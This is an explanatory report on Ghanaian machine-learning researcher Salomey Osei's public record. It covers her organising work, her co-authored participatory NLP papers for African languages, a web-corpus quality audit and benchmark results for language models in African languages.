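# Salomey Osei's public views on responsible AI and African-led AI research

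## Who Salomey Osei is and what she has said in her own name

Salomey Osei is a Ghanaian machine-learning researcher. She trained as a mathematician, worked on language technology with two grassroots groups, Ghana NLP and Masakhane, and then moved to the University of Deusto in Bilbao, Spain, for a doctorate on automated machine learning. She has also helped organise workshops for Black researchers and for women in the field. Responsible AI broadly means building and using AI fairly, safely and accountably, though its meaning varies by author. Most of the arguments about it that carry Osei's name come from papers she wrote with many others. The only sources in her own name are a few short biographies and two blog posts about a panel discussion.

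Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that deals with human language, with uses such as translation, speech recognition and chatbots. Its methods learn from large collections of text and speech, and most African languages have little of either in digital form. Researchers call such languages low-resource, regardless of how many people speak them. Nigatu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the term also covers other missing resources and socio-political factors, a point that the survey *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (2025) takes up. The gap is wide, since African languages make up about a third of the world's total, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Empowering African Languages through NLP* (2025).

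Masakhane is a volunteer research community, founded to build NLP for African languages with African researchers in the lead. Ars Electronica's *Masakhane*, a profile in the community's own voice, describes the mission as research "for Africans, by Africans". It traces the weak position of African languages to colonialism and criticizes technology that "does not understand our names, our cultures, our places, or our history". The community is still active and held a workshop in Lagos in August 2026 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a large African machine-learning gathering.

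Ghana NLP is an open-source group with a narrower focus. It builds data and tools for Ghanaian languages, including a translation app called Khaya. re:publica's speaker profile of another member, Salomey Addo, describes the group's aim as translating local languages such as Twi into English and back.

Readers can easily mistake that other member, Salomey Afua Addo, for Osei. Addo is also a mathematician and also worked with Ghana NLP. In 2020 she gave the interview that appears as Artificial Intelligence Association Ghana's *Interview with Salomey Addo, A Ghanaian NLP Researcher*. University of Cambridge's *Salomey Addo* lists the two women as separate co-authors on three Ghana NLP papers from 2021. The interview is therefore not evidence of Osei's views.

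### From mathematics to automated machine learning

Osei earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics, and later a Master of Philosophy in applied mathematics, at the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (KNUST) in Ghana. She also took a degree in industrial mathematics at the Cameroon centre of the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), which teaches master's students in several African countries. AIMS Cameroon's *Salomey Osei* lists her in the centre's 2017–2019 class. She then joined the 2019/2020 class of the African Masters of Machine Intelligence, a programme at AIMS Ghana, on a scholarship from Google and Facebook.

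Osei's first interest in machine learning was finance. In an early biography on its site, Women in Machine Learning and Data Science (WiMLDS) wrote that she hoped to become "one of the few researchers" applying machine learning to finance, and mentioned the translation of Ghanaian languages second. Her thesis for the machine-intelligence programme was also about finance. Her language work developed alongside this, and by late 2020 she was a team lead at Ghana NLP, where she headed the work on unsupervised methods. These methods learn from raw text without labels added by hand, which makes them attractive for languages with almost no labelled text.

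Osei changed subject again at Deusto. According to the University of Deusto's *Salomey Osei*, her doctoral topic is data-driven decision-making in transport through automated machine learning (AutoML), software that does the specialist's job of choosing and tuning models. A European Union doctoral programme funded her. The programme picked 19 fellows from 191 applicants, according to CORDIS's *6i-DIRS*, the EU's report on it.

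When her most recent dated biography appeared with a journal article in March 2025, she was still a doctoral student and a research assistant at DeustoTech, the university's technology institute. The EU programme ended that September. Searches turn up no thesis record or newer job, so her position in late 2026 is uncertain.

The article has little to do with African languages. *Understanding the Role of Diversity in Ensemble-Based AutoML Methods for Classification Tasks* (Osei, Masegosa and Masegosa, 2025) examines why a popular system called Auto-sklearn works. Auto-sklearn tries many models, uses the results so far to decide what to try next, and then combines models into an ensemble that votes. Across 20 datasets, the search step cut the models' average error rate from about 0.40 to 0.21. The ensemble's members were worse individually, at 0.31, but they disagreed with one another more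 (a diversity score of 0.12 against 0.08), and a vote among models with different weaknesses can cancel out many of their mistakes. "Diversity" here is a statistical property of the models, unrelated to who builds them.

In the article, the three authors present AutoML as a way for people without technical training to use machine learning, and they write that the ensemble kind "democratizes access to advanced machine learning techniques". They make this claim jointly, and their experiments could not test it because no users took part. They also list explainability, meaning how well a person can understand why a model produces a given output, among the factors they left out.

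### The organisations she helped to run

Osei's organising is better documented than her opinions. In August 2020 she started the Accra chapter of Women in Machine Learning and Data Science with Deborah Kanubala and Aseda Addai-Deseh. The parent organisation supports women and gender minorities who work in or study those fields. In ESCALATOR's *Exploring Communities of Practice*, Kanubala described the Accra chapter's mission as providing a safe community where underrepresented groups can thrive in data science and AI. The chapter meets online at least once a month, and by her account its invited speakers are women or come from underrepresented groups nine times out of ten.

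How the chapter began is one of the few things Osei has recounted herself. Osei says in *Journey into Machine Learning and Data Science Part 1* that Addai-Deseh and Kanubala first discussed such a group at the Deep Learning Indaba in Kenya. Kanubala later met Osei on the machine-intelligence programme in Ghana. Moustapha Cisse, then head of Google's Accra office, encouraged them to get involved with the community and share what they knew, and the two decided "to give back". This account gives a motive for teaching people nearby, but Osei does not extend it into an argument about who should control AI research in Africa.

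The same year she joined the organisers of the Black in AI workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Black in AI aims to increase the presence of Black people in the field through workshops, mentoring and forums for finding collaborators. Osei was one of twelve organisers in 2020, according to NeurIPS's *Black in AI*, and one of six in 2021, according to NeurIPS's *Black in AI Workshop* (2021). The 2020 programme was largely technical, with talks by Muyinatu Bell on ultrasound imaging and George Boateng on a bilingual AI teaching assistant for online coding courses. It also included an hour of mentoring roundtables.

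On 30 June 2025 Black in AI (2025) announced that it would not hold the NeurIPS workshop that year and would pause its travel grants. Over eight years it had spent more than $2 million and brought over 600 researchers from more than 40 countries to the conference. Its board chair, Sanmi Koyejo, and its chief executive, Gelyn Watkins, said they wanted to assess the programmes' long-term effect and look for forms of support that could last and grow. They said they had to weigh the "priorities of our supporters", among other things, and that the mission had not changed. Osei had served the organisation and also benefited from it, as AIMS Cameroon lists a Black in AI grant among her awards.

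In 2021 she was also one of twelve organisers of a Women in Machine Learning workshop. According to Microsoft Research, three doctoral students founded the event in 2006 to give women in the field a place to meet and share their research. NeurIPS's *WiML Workshop 2* lists the aims as increasing the number of women in machine learning, helping them succeed professionally, and increasing their influence in the field.

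Osei's organising turned to African languages in July 2022, when she and Bonaventure Dossou, then a researcher at the Mila institute in Canada, ran a two-hour social at another large conference, ICML. Anyone could attend without paying to register. ICML's *Building NLP for African Languages* gives the purpose as learning more about African languages, current research and related initiatives. Masakhane's *Building NLP in Africa* (2022), the invitation to the social, opens by describing African NLP as "more than just a lack of data" and then calls it expression, decolonisation, poetry, literature and music. Osei is named a few lines below, but this is the community's standard invitation, so it can't be taken as her personal statement. The same words open Masakhane's *Building NLP in Africa* (2022) page for a second conference, IJCAI, a week later.

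### Her stated aims

Osei's biographies are the closest thing to a statement of purpose. They are in the third person, and she may not have written every word, but the same phrases recur so often across institutions that she probably supplied them. In the fullest version, from Black in AI (2020), she wants "to help bring African languages to the NLP map", is passionate about mentoring students, "especially females in STEM", and aims in the long term to share her knowledge by lecturing.

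According to the early WiMLDS biography, she hoped to lecture at a university in Ghana. She seems to have done so before leaving for Spain, because the speakers' list for Data Science Network's *Ghana Data Science Summit 2021 (IndabaX Ghana)* (2021) introduces her as a lecturer at Bluecrest University College. Later biographies still mention lecturing, but not Ghana.

Responsible AI, ethics and fairness are not mentioned in any of Osei's six profiles, which are those from AIMS Cameroon, Black in AI, Deusto, WiMLDS, the journal and the data-sharing site behind OpenML's *Salomey Osei*. Short biographies have little room, but two of her fellow organisers raised these subjects in theirs on the Black in AI page. Charles Earl wrote of technology that is "transparent, equitable, and just", and Krystal Maughan listed provable fairness as a research topic. Osei wrote about languages, mentoring and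 teaching. Her stated aim of putting African languages on the map is about inclusion, but it doesn't specify who should do the work or own the results.

Searches turn up no interview with Osei and no recorded talk of her own. The Ghana summit's page gives no title for her session. She moderated a panel that the Accra chapter filmed, and her written reports of it are the longest texts under her name alone.

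### The Accra panel

The panel, held in 2020, was the Accra chapter's first event. Osei and Addai-Deseh asked five women about their careers, and Osei wrote up the discussion in two parts on the chapter's blog. She wrote it some time later, since she describes several speakers as holding jobs they took after the panel.

The chapter regularly writes up its sessions, so the posts are partly minutes. Osei went through the panellists' answers one by one without saying which views she shared or rejected. Her own verdict was only to praise their "great insights". A reader can fairly infer that she thought the conversation worth passing on to other women, but it would be a mistake to quote a panellist's opinion as hers. Quoting the panellists also requires some care, because the posts paraphrase them loosely and switch between "she" and "I".

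Addai-Deseh asked the women to introduce themselves and Osei asked what obstacles they had met in their careers, so responsible AI came up in the posts only where panellists chose to mention it. Nyalleng Moorosi, who worked at Google and later moved to the Distributed AI Research Institute, had done research on privacy and fairness. In Osei's paraphrase, Moorosi believed that machine learning can work for everybody and should endanger no one. Moorosi was also a founding member of the Deep Learning Indaba, and explained that its founders created it so that Africans could build and use these technologies themselves, in line with how they understand their own world. Moorosi's explanation is the clearest case for African-led AI in the two posts. It matches the Indaba's public aims. University of Pretoria's *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona* describes a space where attendees can see themselves as shaping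 technologies "that they can own".

Sara Hooker, then a research scientist at Google, approached inclusion through engineering. She wanted to look beyond test accuracy to models that need few resources and can run in regions with poor connectivity, and she named fairness and interpretability as interests. Osei's post credits these remarks only to "Sarah", and another panellist was called Sarah Oppan, but the speaker is clearly Hooker because she grew up in Mozambique and took a job at Google. Oppan led data analysis at Ecobank and has a separate entry further down.

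The second half, which Osei reported in *Journey into Machine Learning and Data Science Part II*, dealt largely with being a woman in technical jobs. Moorosi recalled people asking whether she was the new intern, and said the real damage begins when such questions make a person lose sight of her own worth. Hooker said that at first she buried these experiences and tried to get through the next 24 hours. She later came to think that women should share them, because those who face the problem alone tend to blame themselves. Hooker's view is close to the reasoning behind the chapter that Osei had just helped to found.

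Oppan said the West has rich data, while data "in our part of the world" is scarce and unclean and can spoil a model, so she makes do with what she has and checks her work. Amerley Ampofo, an analytics manager at the telecoms company MTN, was more optimistic. She recalled that data was almost impossible to find in the early 2000s, but said there now seemed to be plenty online, at least for practice. The two accounts are compatible, since a practice dataset from the internet is of little help to a bank that needs clean records of its own customers.

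Language data has a similar problem, which is partly one of access. Abdulmumin (2026) reports that panellists at Masakhane's 2026 workshop in Lagos discussed the archives of African media organisations. One in Kano, in northern Nigeria, holds more than 16 terabytes of data from five years.

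## The argument for African-led research in papers she co-wrote

Osei's biographies contain no argument for African-led research, but two papers she co-wrote do. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) wrote *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* on behalf of Masakhane. Osei is one of more than 40 named authors, and the first "author" is the symbol ∀, which stands for the whole community. An earlier Masakhane paper that Osei did not co-write, *Masakhane – Machine Translation For Africa* (2020), explains the symbol as part of a rebellion against the status that researchers attach to author order. Azunre, Osei and colleagues (2021) set out the plans of Ghana NLP in *NLP for Ghanaian Languages*, which lists Osei second of 27 authors. Neither paper identifies her individual contribution, so the claims below are joint ones.

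### Why more data is not enough

Nekoto and colleagues trace the shortage of African-language text to social causes, including the imprisonment of writers who published novels in their own languages and poor access to doctoral study. The shortage also perpetuates itself, because people who find nothing online in their language have little reason to write in it there, whereas English text made translation systems possible and those systems encouraged more text. The shortage has little to do with the number of speakers. In May 2020, Afrikaans had about 91,000 Wikipedia articles for 17.5 million speakers, while Igbo had about 1,500 for 27 million.

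Technology companies also neglected Ghana's languages. When Azunre and colleagues wrote their paper, Google and Microsoft translated several African languages but no Ghanaian one. The Chinese company Baidu offered Twi, but Azunre and colleagues found that its output often made no sense. They argued that the lack of reliable translation hurts Ghanaians abroad who want to learn their languages, and health workers who must reach remote areas in an emergency.

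Nekoto and colleagues argue that researchers are missing as well as text, so an outside team could not solve the problem just by collecting text. They say that text gathered without speakers is often unreliable. Someone who cannot read a language will not notice that a sentence is paired with the wrong translation, or that the spelling follows two different conventions. Much of the existing text also comes from religious publishers and covers a narrow range of subjects. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 affiliations at the five major NLP conferences were African.

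### Speakers in every role

To show where speakers are missing, the authors divide the making of a translation system into six roles.

| Role | Work | Common obstacle for African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Use the translations or live with their effects | Low past demand for written content |
| Content creators | Write or record in the language | Missing keyboards, poor access to technology |
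| Translators | Translate that content | Little digital content to work from |
| Curators | Choose and check the text for a dataset | Outsiders cannot find sources or spot errors |
| Language technologists | Train the models | Few local researchers, little computing power |
| Evaluators | Judge the output | Cannot read it, so they rely on automatic scores |

They propose that the people in these roles should come from the countries concerned or speak the languages. If that is impossible, people who know the language and people who know the technology should at least teach each other. Crowd-sourcing, in which speakers only supply data, is the lowest level of participation in this scheme. At the highest level, speakers also define the problem and interpret the results. The practical reason is that the roles depend on one another. A translator who sees that a dataset mixes dialects can improve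 the model only if she can reach the person training it or learn to train it herself.

Masakhane set no entry requirements and assigned no fixed roles. Volunteers met online every week, voted on agendas and followed tutorials for training a model on Google's free computing service. Someone who joined wanting to translate teaching material could end up building a translation model. Although Masakhane was African-led, foreign researchers could join, and many acted as mentors.

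Within a year the community had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Thirty-three of them contributed 46 benchmarks, the study's term for trained models with published test scores. The authors count translations from English into 39 African languages, although their list of results has 33 once repeats are removed. Other volunteers made new data. A group of Nigerians translated their own writings, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers.

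Eleven volunteers then judged the output in nine languages, often with help from family or friends. In ten days they corrected 707 machine translations of text from a COVID-19 survey and TED talks. A program compared each machine translation with its corrected version using BLEU, a measure of overlapping words and phrases that runs here from 0 to 100. Corrections usually stay close to the machine's wording, which should raise the scores, yet most were well below those on the standard test of religious text. Igbo scored 34.9 on the standard test but 11.9 on the COVID survey, and Nigerian Pidgin scored 23.3 and 3.0. Yoruba, however, scored higher on the survey, at 85.9 compared with 38.6.

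The authors conclude that the standard scores exaggerated quality. They attribute the contrast between Igbo and Yoruba to dialect, because the Igbo training text mixed several dialects and the evaluator had to settle on one. Some evaluators may also have been stricter than others. Most languages had a single evaluator, and the COVID survey had only 39 sentences. The two Hausa evaluators agreed only modestly, with a correlation of 0.56. The medical vocabulary was also harder than the religious text, so human evaluation alone does not explain the drop.

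Nekoto and colleagues call the project an experiment, but no conventional team tried the same languages on the same budget for comparison. The results show that volunteers can do this work across many languages at once, and that speakers catch failures that an automatic score misses. But they do not show that participation produces better translation systems than a well-funded outside team that hires speakers would.

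### A worked example: 25,421 sentences in Twi

For a Ghana NLP project described in *English-Twi Parallel Corpus for Machine Translation*, Azunre, Osei and colleagues (2021) built a parallel corpus of English sentences paired with their translations in Akuapem Twi, a dialect of Ghana's most widely spoken language. They drew 50,000 English sentences at random from Tatoeba, an open online collection. A model from the University of Helsinki produced a draft translation of each.

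Ten researchers who spoke the dialect received 5,000 pairs each and scored every draft from 1 to 10. They rewrote anything below 8 and kept anything above it. A second person checked the drafts that scored exactly 8. After two months they had finished 25,421 pairs, about half the target. Separately, volunteers translated 697 sentences through an online form. In-house speakers and linguists corrected these, and the team set them aside as a test set.

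Retraining the Helsinki model on the corpus raised its BLEU score from 0.694 to 0.720, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is small, and the team's settings counted only matching single words, so the score does not measure word order. Testers did report fewer glaring errors.

The checkers earned $1 for every 50 sentences, or about $510 for the finished corpus. Professional linguists charged about $1 per sentence, which would have come to more than $25,000. The authors estimate that starting from machine drafts cut the cost by about half. Most of the remaining difference must come from the low pay. The authors write that they hope to pay more fairly in future.

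Native speakers improved the drafts but missed some errors. In one pair they approved, the Twi for "turn on the gas" means "keep an eye on the gas". The authors later found the mistake and reported it. The process also fell short of the participatory ideal because the English text was drawn at random, not chosen for its relevance to Ghana, and included words such as "Paris" and "Boston".

### Which languages get left out

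Osei's co-author Paul Azunre, a co-founder of Ghana NLP and the first author of both Ghanaian papers, gave a keynote at the 2021 Black in AI workshop, which Osei helped to organise. In the abstract, *NLPGhana*, he argued that the forces behind the neglect of African languages were "being replicated internally within Africa". Landmark studies favoured widely spoken languages such as Swahili, Yoruba, Amharic and Zulu, he wrote, and left Ghanaian ones for "Future Work". There is no record of whether Osei shared this view.

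The Masakhane study only partly supports him. Its benchmarks include Dendi, with about 257,000 speakers, and it places 16 of its target languages in the most neglected category of a standard ranking. But Akan (the group of dialects that includes Twi), Ewe, Ga and Dagbani are all missing, even though one of the authors was Ghanaian. This is partly because participants chose the languages they valued most, so coverage depended on who volunteered as well as on how many people speak a language. An open invitation therefore favours countries that already have many machine learning students.

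Azunre and colleagues at Ghana NLP started with Akan because it has the most speakers. They also selected four languages from northern Ghana (Dagaare, Dagbani, Gonja and Gurune) because the north is poorer and has fewer digital resources.

Five years later, Adu Gyamfi, Azunre and colleagues (2026) released 41,513 sentence pairs in five languages in *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora*, which Osei did not co-write. Four of the languages are southern, and one of these, Twi, has 14,875 pairs. Kusaal, the northern language, has 5,000, but it had no digital corpus before. Adu Gyamfi and colleagues still complain that most African datasets concentrate on a handful of large languages.

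### Unpaid work and foreign money

Most participants in these projects were volunteers. In The Good Robot's interview *Datasets for African Languages with David Adelani*, Adelani, a Nigerian member of Masakhane, said it was difficult to motivate the more than 40 annotators on a later project. Some worked for over ten hours without pay. He said that a conference deadline and knowing their names would be on the paper helped most. He contrasted this with earlier projects that had left speakers out, or had used their help without proper pay or credit. Authorship is worth much more to a student who wants a research career than to a market trader or a schoolteacher.

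Azunre was blunter in a 2025 interview with The Labari Journal, *Paul Azunre Is Building AI for Ghanaian Languages*. He said his group's biggest challenge was the lack of money to pay people for steady work. He accused companies, including Meta, of using "open source" as a trick to get data and labour. He argued that open source works in the West because developers there have good salaries and free time.

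His own group, Ghana NLP, could also face a version of this objection, since it says its more than 500 contributors work voluntarily. Azunre answers in the undated *Interview with Dr. Paul Azunre* that the group turns its research into paid products so that it can reinvest the value in Ghanaian communities. The 2026 corpora went further by using paid professional translators, but Google provided the money.

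The earlier work also had foreign support. Google Cloud gave Masakhane a grant for its larger models, and Microsoft supplied computing power for the Twi corpus. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (Belay, Hussen and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 2,200 papers from 2005 to 2025, shows the same pattern across the field. The main funders included the US National Science Foundation and Google, alongside South Africa's National Research Foundation. Most of the institutions that contributed the most papers were outside Africa. That count understates African involvement because it records where people work, not where they come from, so Osei's papers from Bilbao would count as Spanish.

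Dependence on foreign donors has not ended. According to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), the Gates Foundation, Google.org and a Microsoft laboratory now back LINGUA Africa, a Masakhane language project. The authors conclude from Masakhane's growth that a network of volunteers can build important skills without much state investment.

Azunre calls large technology companies "a double-edged sword". He says Google's two gifts, worth more than $50,000 in total, stimulated the group's research, but other investors offered to buy everything it made "for peanuts". He wants the Ghanaian government to spend a fixed share of national income on local research, though only if it awards the money on merit. Neither of Osei's two papers mentions a funder choosing the languages or shaping the results. They do report that a shortage of money stopped the Twi project halfway and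 ruled out professional translators.

### Does local authorship make a system responsible?

Adelani gives a good reason to think it helps. He says people who take part in building a system notice whom it fails, such as when a model works for Bantu languages but not for West African ones. The Igbo result is an example, since it took an Igbo speaker to see how poor the translations were.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, also saw Masakhane's translation project as an attempt to empower its participants, who could object to decisions as well as supply data. But they warned that companies could use the results for profit and give little back. Azunre says something like this happened. By his account, Meta built its translation model NLLB partly on Twi data his group had released, then overshadowed local developers with a model he considers poor. He runs a competing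 service, so he is not a neutral judge of NLLB's quality.

Local researchers also differ from the local public. A graduate in Accra can judge a Twi sentence better than an engineer in California can, but may know little about what a farmer in the north needs. Most of the 37 people who answered a Masakhane survey in February 2020 were undergraduates, and the community worked through Slack and GitHub, a site for sharing code. Birhane and colleagues note that open invitations typically miss the worst-off, including people who read poorly or have no spare time. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) describes Masakhane as driven by technologists, though it acknowledges that they use the languages themselves. The paper praises Masakhane's success but suggests that researchers should first discuss their goals with the wider community.

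Local authorship doesn't guarantee safety either. Azunre says doctors in remote communities use his group's tools with patients, where an error like the one about the gas could do serious harm. The two Ghanaian papers from 2021 name health workers as beneficiaries but report no trial with them. Local authors are better placed to find such errors, but someone still has to test the systems, handle complaints and have the power to withdraw a bad one.

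### Building AI or consuming it

The debate has since widened from translation to AI as a whole. In July 2026 Isaac Wiafe, a professor at the University of Ghana who did not co-write either of Osei's two papers, gave a lecture called "Why AI is Irrelevant to Ghana". His abstract makes the narrower claim that AI "in its current form and trajectory" has limited value for the country's development.

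According to the University of Ghana's *AI Must Serve Ghana’s Development rather than Deepen Digital Dependence*, Wiafe believes that Ghana has repeatedly adopted digital technology without capturing its full value, and could do so again with AI. He wants the country to create AI as well as consume it, and proposes investing in local data, training, shared computing and university research. This resembles Moorosi's explanation of why the Deep Learning Indaba began.

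His own research complicates the argument for building, because it points to two problems that Ghanaian software would not solve. He studied minibus drivers, hairdressers, food vendors and other informal workers, and found that many had heard of AI but very few understood how it could help their businesses. He also pointed out that AI can predict Ghana's recurring floods, but a prediction only helps if institutions act on it in time.

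The Twi corpus suggests that building AI is hard to separate from consuming it. Its makers used a Finnish model, an international sentence collection and Microsoft's computers, and added the missing knowledge of Twi. Azunre wants to go further, with local ownership of everything from the data to the finished product, and he recommends building small models that work offline rather than imitating Silicon Valley. Both approaches need trained people. In *University of Ghana bemoans delay in AI curricula approval*, Asante (2026) reports Wiafe's complaint that some AI courses go out of date while they wait for Ghana's regulator to approve them.

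## What studies she co-wrote found about data and model performance

Both papers argue that African languages have too little text and that much of it is unreliable. Two larger studies measured the problem. A 2021 audit checked text collected from the web, and a 2024 benchmark tested language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Osei co-wrote the audit with 51 other people and the benchmark with 26, including Sara Hooker from the Accra panel.

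### Text that does not match its label

Developers train models on huge collections of text that programs gather from the web and sort by language, mostly without anyone reading it. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked 205 corpora from five such collections. Each corpus is the part of a collection labelled with one language or language pair. Some languages, such as Swahili, appear in several collections, so the corpora cover fewer than 205 distinct languages.

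The team recruited 51 volunteers who together knew about 70 languages well. The sample was usually 100 random lines from each corpus, or every line if there were fewer. One person labelled each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all, such as a string of product codes. In parallel corpora, a sentence pair could also be labelled a wrong translation. For languages that no one on the team spoke, volunteers used dictionaries and web searches. The team asked them to be forgiving, so the results are closer to an upper limit on quality.

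In 87 of the 205 corpora, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15 none of it was. The team focused on the smallest corpora, so these figures do not describe web text as a whole.

| Collection | Corpora checked | Correct, all languages counted equally | Correct, weighted by size | Corpora under half correct | Corpora with nothing correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (parallel) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 | 7 |
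| ParaCrawl (parallel) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 | 0 |
| WikiMatrix (parallel) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 | 1 |
| OSCAR (one language) | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 | 7 |
| mC4 (one language) | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 | 0 |

Of the 15 empty corpora, the seven in OSCAR were trivial cases with fewer than 100 lines each. The Somali one, for example, had 42 lines, none of them in Somali. CCAligned's failures were more serious. It had 71,253 pairs for English and Tswana, 73,022 for English and Fula, and 88,441 for English and Wolof, but the volunteers found no correct pairs in any of the three samples. About 95% of the Wolof sample was not language, and 18% was pornographic.

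The English–Akan corpus in CCAligned has only 478 pairs, few enough to check them all. The published percentages match a full count: 68 pairs were correct, 224 were wrong translations, 92 were in the wrong language and 94 were not language. A developer who trusted the label would have expected seven times as many correct pairs as there were. Ghana NLP's Twi corpus is more than 50 times as large.

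### How a large corpus can be almost empty

CCAligned's makers paired web pages whose addresses differed only in a language code and used a program to identify the languages. They then matched the pages line by line and did no further filtering. An address can contain the code for Wolof even if the page is a list of product names.

Language-identification programs also make mistakes, especially with languages they do not cover. They tend to label text in those languages as a similar-looking language they do cover. In mC4, much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, and much of the text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda.

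Even a small error rate can fill a rare language's data with pages in other languages. If a program mistakes one page in 10,000 for Wolof, a billion pages in other languages would yield 100,000 false Wolof pages, which could easily outnumber the real ones.

Developers had missed these faults partly because they tested their collections mainly on larger languages. A random line from mC4 has more than a 63% chance of being in one of eight large languages, for which the text is nearly perfect. African-language corpora were among the worst, but quality also depended on how the text was collected. ParaCrawl's makers selected websites before collecting text, and its English–Swahili corpus was 85% correct.

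The audit partly weakens the argument for putting speakers in every role. In a check on CCAligned, people who did not know a language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was usable. Anyone can spot product codes in a supposed Wolof corpus. But agreement fell to 66% when they chose among all six detailed labels, and it still takes a speaker to catch a plausible but wrong sentence, like the Twi one about the gas.

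Finding bad data is also easier than repairing it. A stricter language filter raised the share of correct sentences in CCAligned's Lingala corpus from 8% to 80%, but it removed half of the correct sentences and left only about 3,000 sentences in total.

Kreutzer and colleagues also looked for an effect of data quality on translation, using 21 languages for which they had both audit results and a model's scores. Translation quality correlated with the share of good sentences (0.44), the size of the corpus (0.66) and, most strongly, the estimated number of good sentences (0.73). This supports the idea that bad data harms models, but the audit did not measure harm to users.

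### The same questions in 17 African languages

Most early benchmarks for African languages set fairly simple tasks. Osei co-wrote two of them, MasakhaNER (2021), on finding names in text, and AfriSenti (2023), on the sentiment of tweets. Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024), in *IrokoBench*, wanted to test reasoning and knowledge. Their benchmark has three parts:

- 600 pairs of sentences, where the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither
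- 500 multiple-choice questions on geography, microeconomics, international law, elementary mathematics and general facts
- 250 school mathematics problems in words

The team hired professional translators to put existing English questions into 17 African languages, including Twi and Ewe from Ghana. The Ewe, Lingala and Wolof translators worked from French. Language coordinators corrected poor translations before anyone was paid. The team paid about $356 in Nigeria and $550 in South Africa for 1,020 of the sentence-pair items, or 35 to 54 cents per item. The checkers of the Twi corpus earned far less, but they were only correcting drafts. Much of the money again came from abroad, through the Lacuna Fund, whose founders include Google.org and the Rockefeller Foundation.

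The team tested 16 models. The table gives average scores out of 100 for six of them. The African averages cover 16 languages and exclude Vai, which appears only in the mathematics part.

| Model | English | African languages | African questions translated into English first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.9 | 59.0 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 58.3 | 49.1 |
| Claude Opus | 73.3 | 42.3 | 45.6 |
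| Gemma 2 27B (open) | 76.3 | 37.1 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open) | 73.5 | 34.0 | 46.5 |
| Command-R (open) | 71.7 | 25.6 | 45.4 |

Even the best model lost 28 points on average when the questions were in African languages, and the gap was much larger in some languages. On the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25, GPT-4o scored 87 in English, 77 in Swahili, 43 in Twi and 34 in Ewe. In mathematics, it scored 84 in English and 9 in Ewe.

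These figures are also favourable, because the team tried five wordings of the instructions and reported each model's best result. GPT-4o's multiple-choice average for African languages was 60 with its best wording but 55 across all five.

Translating the questions into English first helps to show whether a model fails because it can't do the task or because it doesn't understand the language. The team used NLLB, the Meta translation model that Azunre criticised. With translation, Llama's mathematics score rose from 25 to 46, so it could solve many problems it had failed in the original language. GPT-4o's score fell from 53 to 43, presumably because it understood most of the languages better than NLLB could translate them. In Ewe, however, translation raised GPT-4o's score from 9 to 24. Adelani and colleagues note that users may not want to translate every request into English, even where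 it helps.

### What a translated test leaves out

Translating one set of questions makes results directly comparable across languages, but the translations still reflect the culture of the source. Students in the United States compiled the original multiple-choice questions, and some of the sentence pairs come from the American magazine *Slate*. Adelani and colleagues chose subjects they considered culturally neutral. A model that scores well in Twi can therefore handle general questions in Twi, but it may not know Ghanaian land law or local farming. Adelani and colleagues also acknowledge that translated sentences can sound unnatural and that their 17 languages come from only three language families.

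The Lingala sentence-pair test appears to be faulty. All five models with published scores for each language got between 32% and 34% on it, almost exactly what guessing would give, and translating the pairs into English made no difference. Yet GPT-4o got 61% on the Lingala multiple-choice questions. Mismatched sentences or answers in the sentence-pair test would explain these results better than five models failing in the same way.

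In the benchmark, AfroXLMR-76L, a small model whose developers included Adelani, scored 65.7 on the sentence pairs, slightly above GPT-4o at 64.3. Its training data included text in all the languages tested and 400,000 English examples of the same task. The result shows the value of suitable training, which a team anywhere could provide. Neither the audit nor the benchmark compared African-led teams with others, so neither shows whether African-led research produces better models.

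### Newer models

Scores have risen a great deal since GPT-4o. As of March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.7 on the Sahara leaderboard for African languages, which is run by UBC NLP, a research group at the University of British Columbia. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, scored 36.0. The best open model listed scored 29.9, so the gap between open and proprietary models remained. These scores cover only African languages, so they do not show how far models still lag behind their English performance.

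*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares model scores in English and African languages, but only for models from 2025 and earlier. GPT-4.1 averaged 81 in English and 67 across 14 African languages. That 14-point gap is half of GPT-4o's on IrokoBench, but the tasks differ, and the 14 languages do not include Twi or Ewe, two of the hardest languages in IrokoBench.

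Interfaze's *Multilingual Q&A* gives scores by language for 2026 models. Interfaze sells AI and ranks its own model first, so comparing languages within each rival model is more useful than the ranking. Grok 4.3 scored 92% in French, 88% in Swahili and 76% in Yoruba. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88%, 80% and 67% in the same languages. Swahili has moved close to the European languages on this test, but Yoruba still trails.

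Stronger models have even higher overall averages. Claude Fable 5.1 led the Global MMLU benchmark, a multilingual test of knowledge, with 94% in September 2026, according to AnotherWrapper (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% on MGSM, which IrokoBench's mathematics test is based on, in Vals AI's *MGSM* (2026). MGSM includes Swahili but not Twi or Ewe. A high multilingual average can therefore hide poor performance in a particular language, just as the size-weighted averages hid empty corpora in the audit. Separate scores for smaller African languages are hard to find for the strongest models of late 2026.

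### New data, especially speech

Azime and colleagues calculate that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large recent collection of training text that excludes English. They warn that their results depend heavily on the program used to identify languages, a main source of error in their audit.

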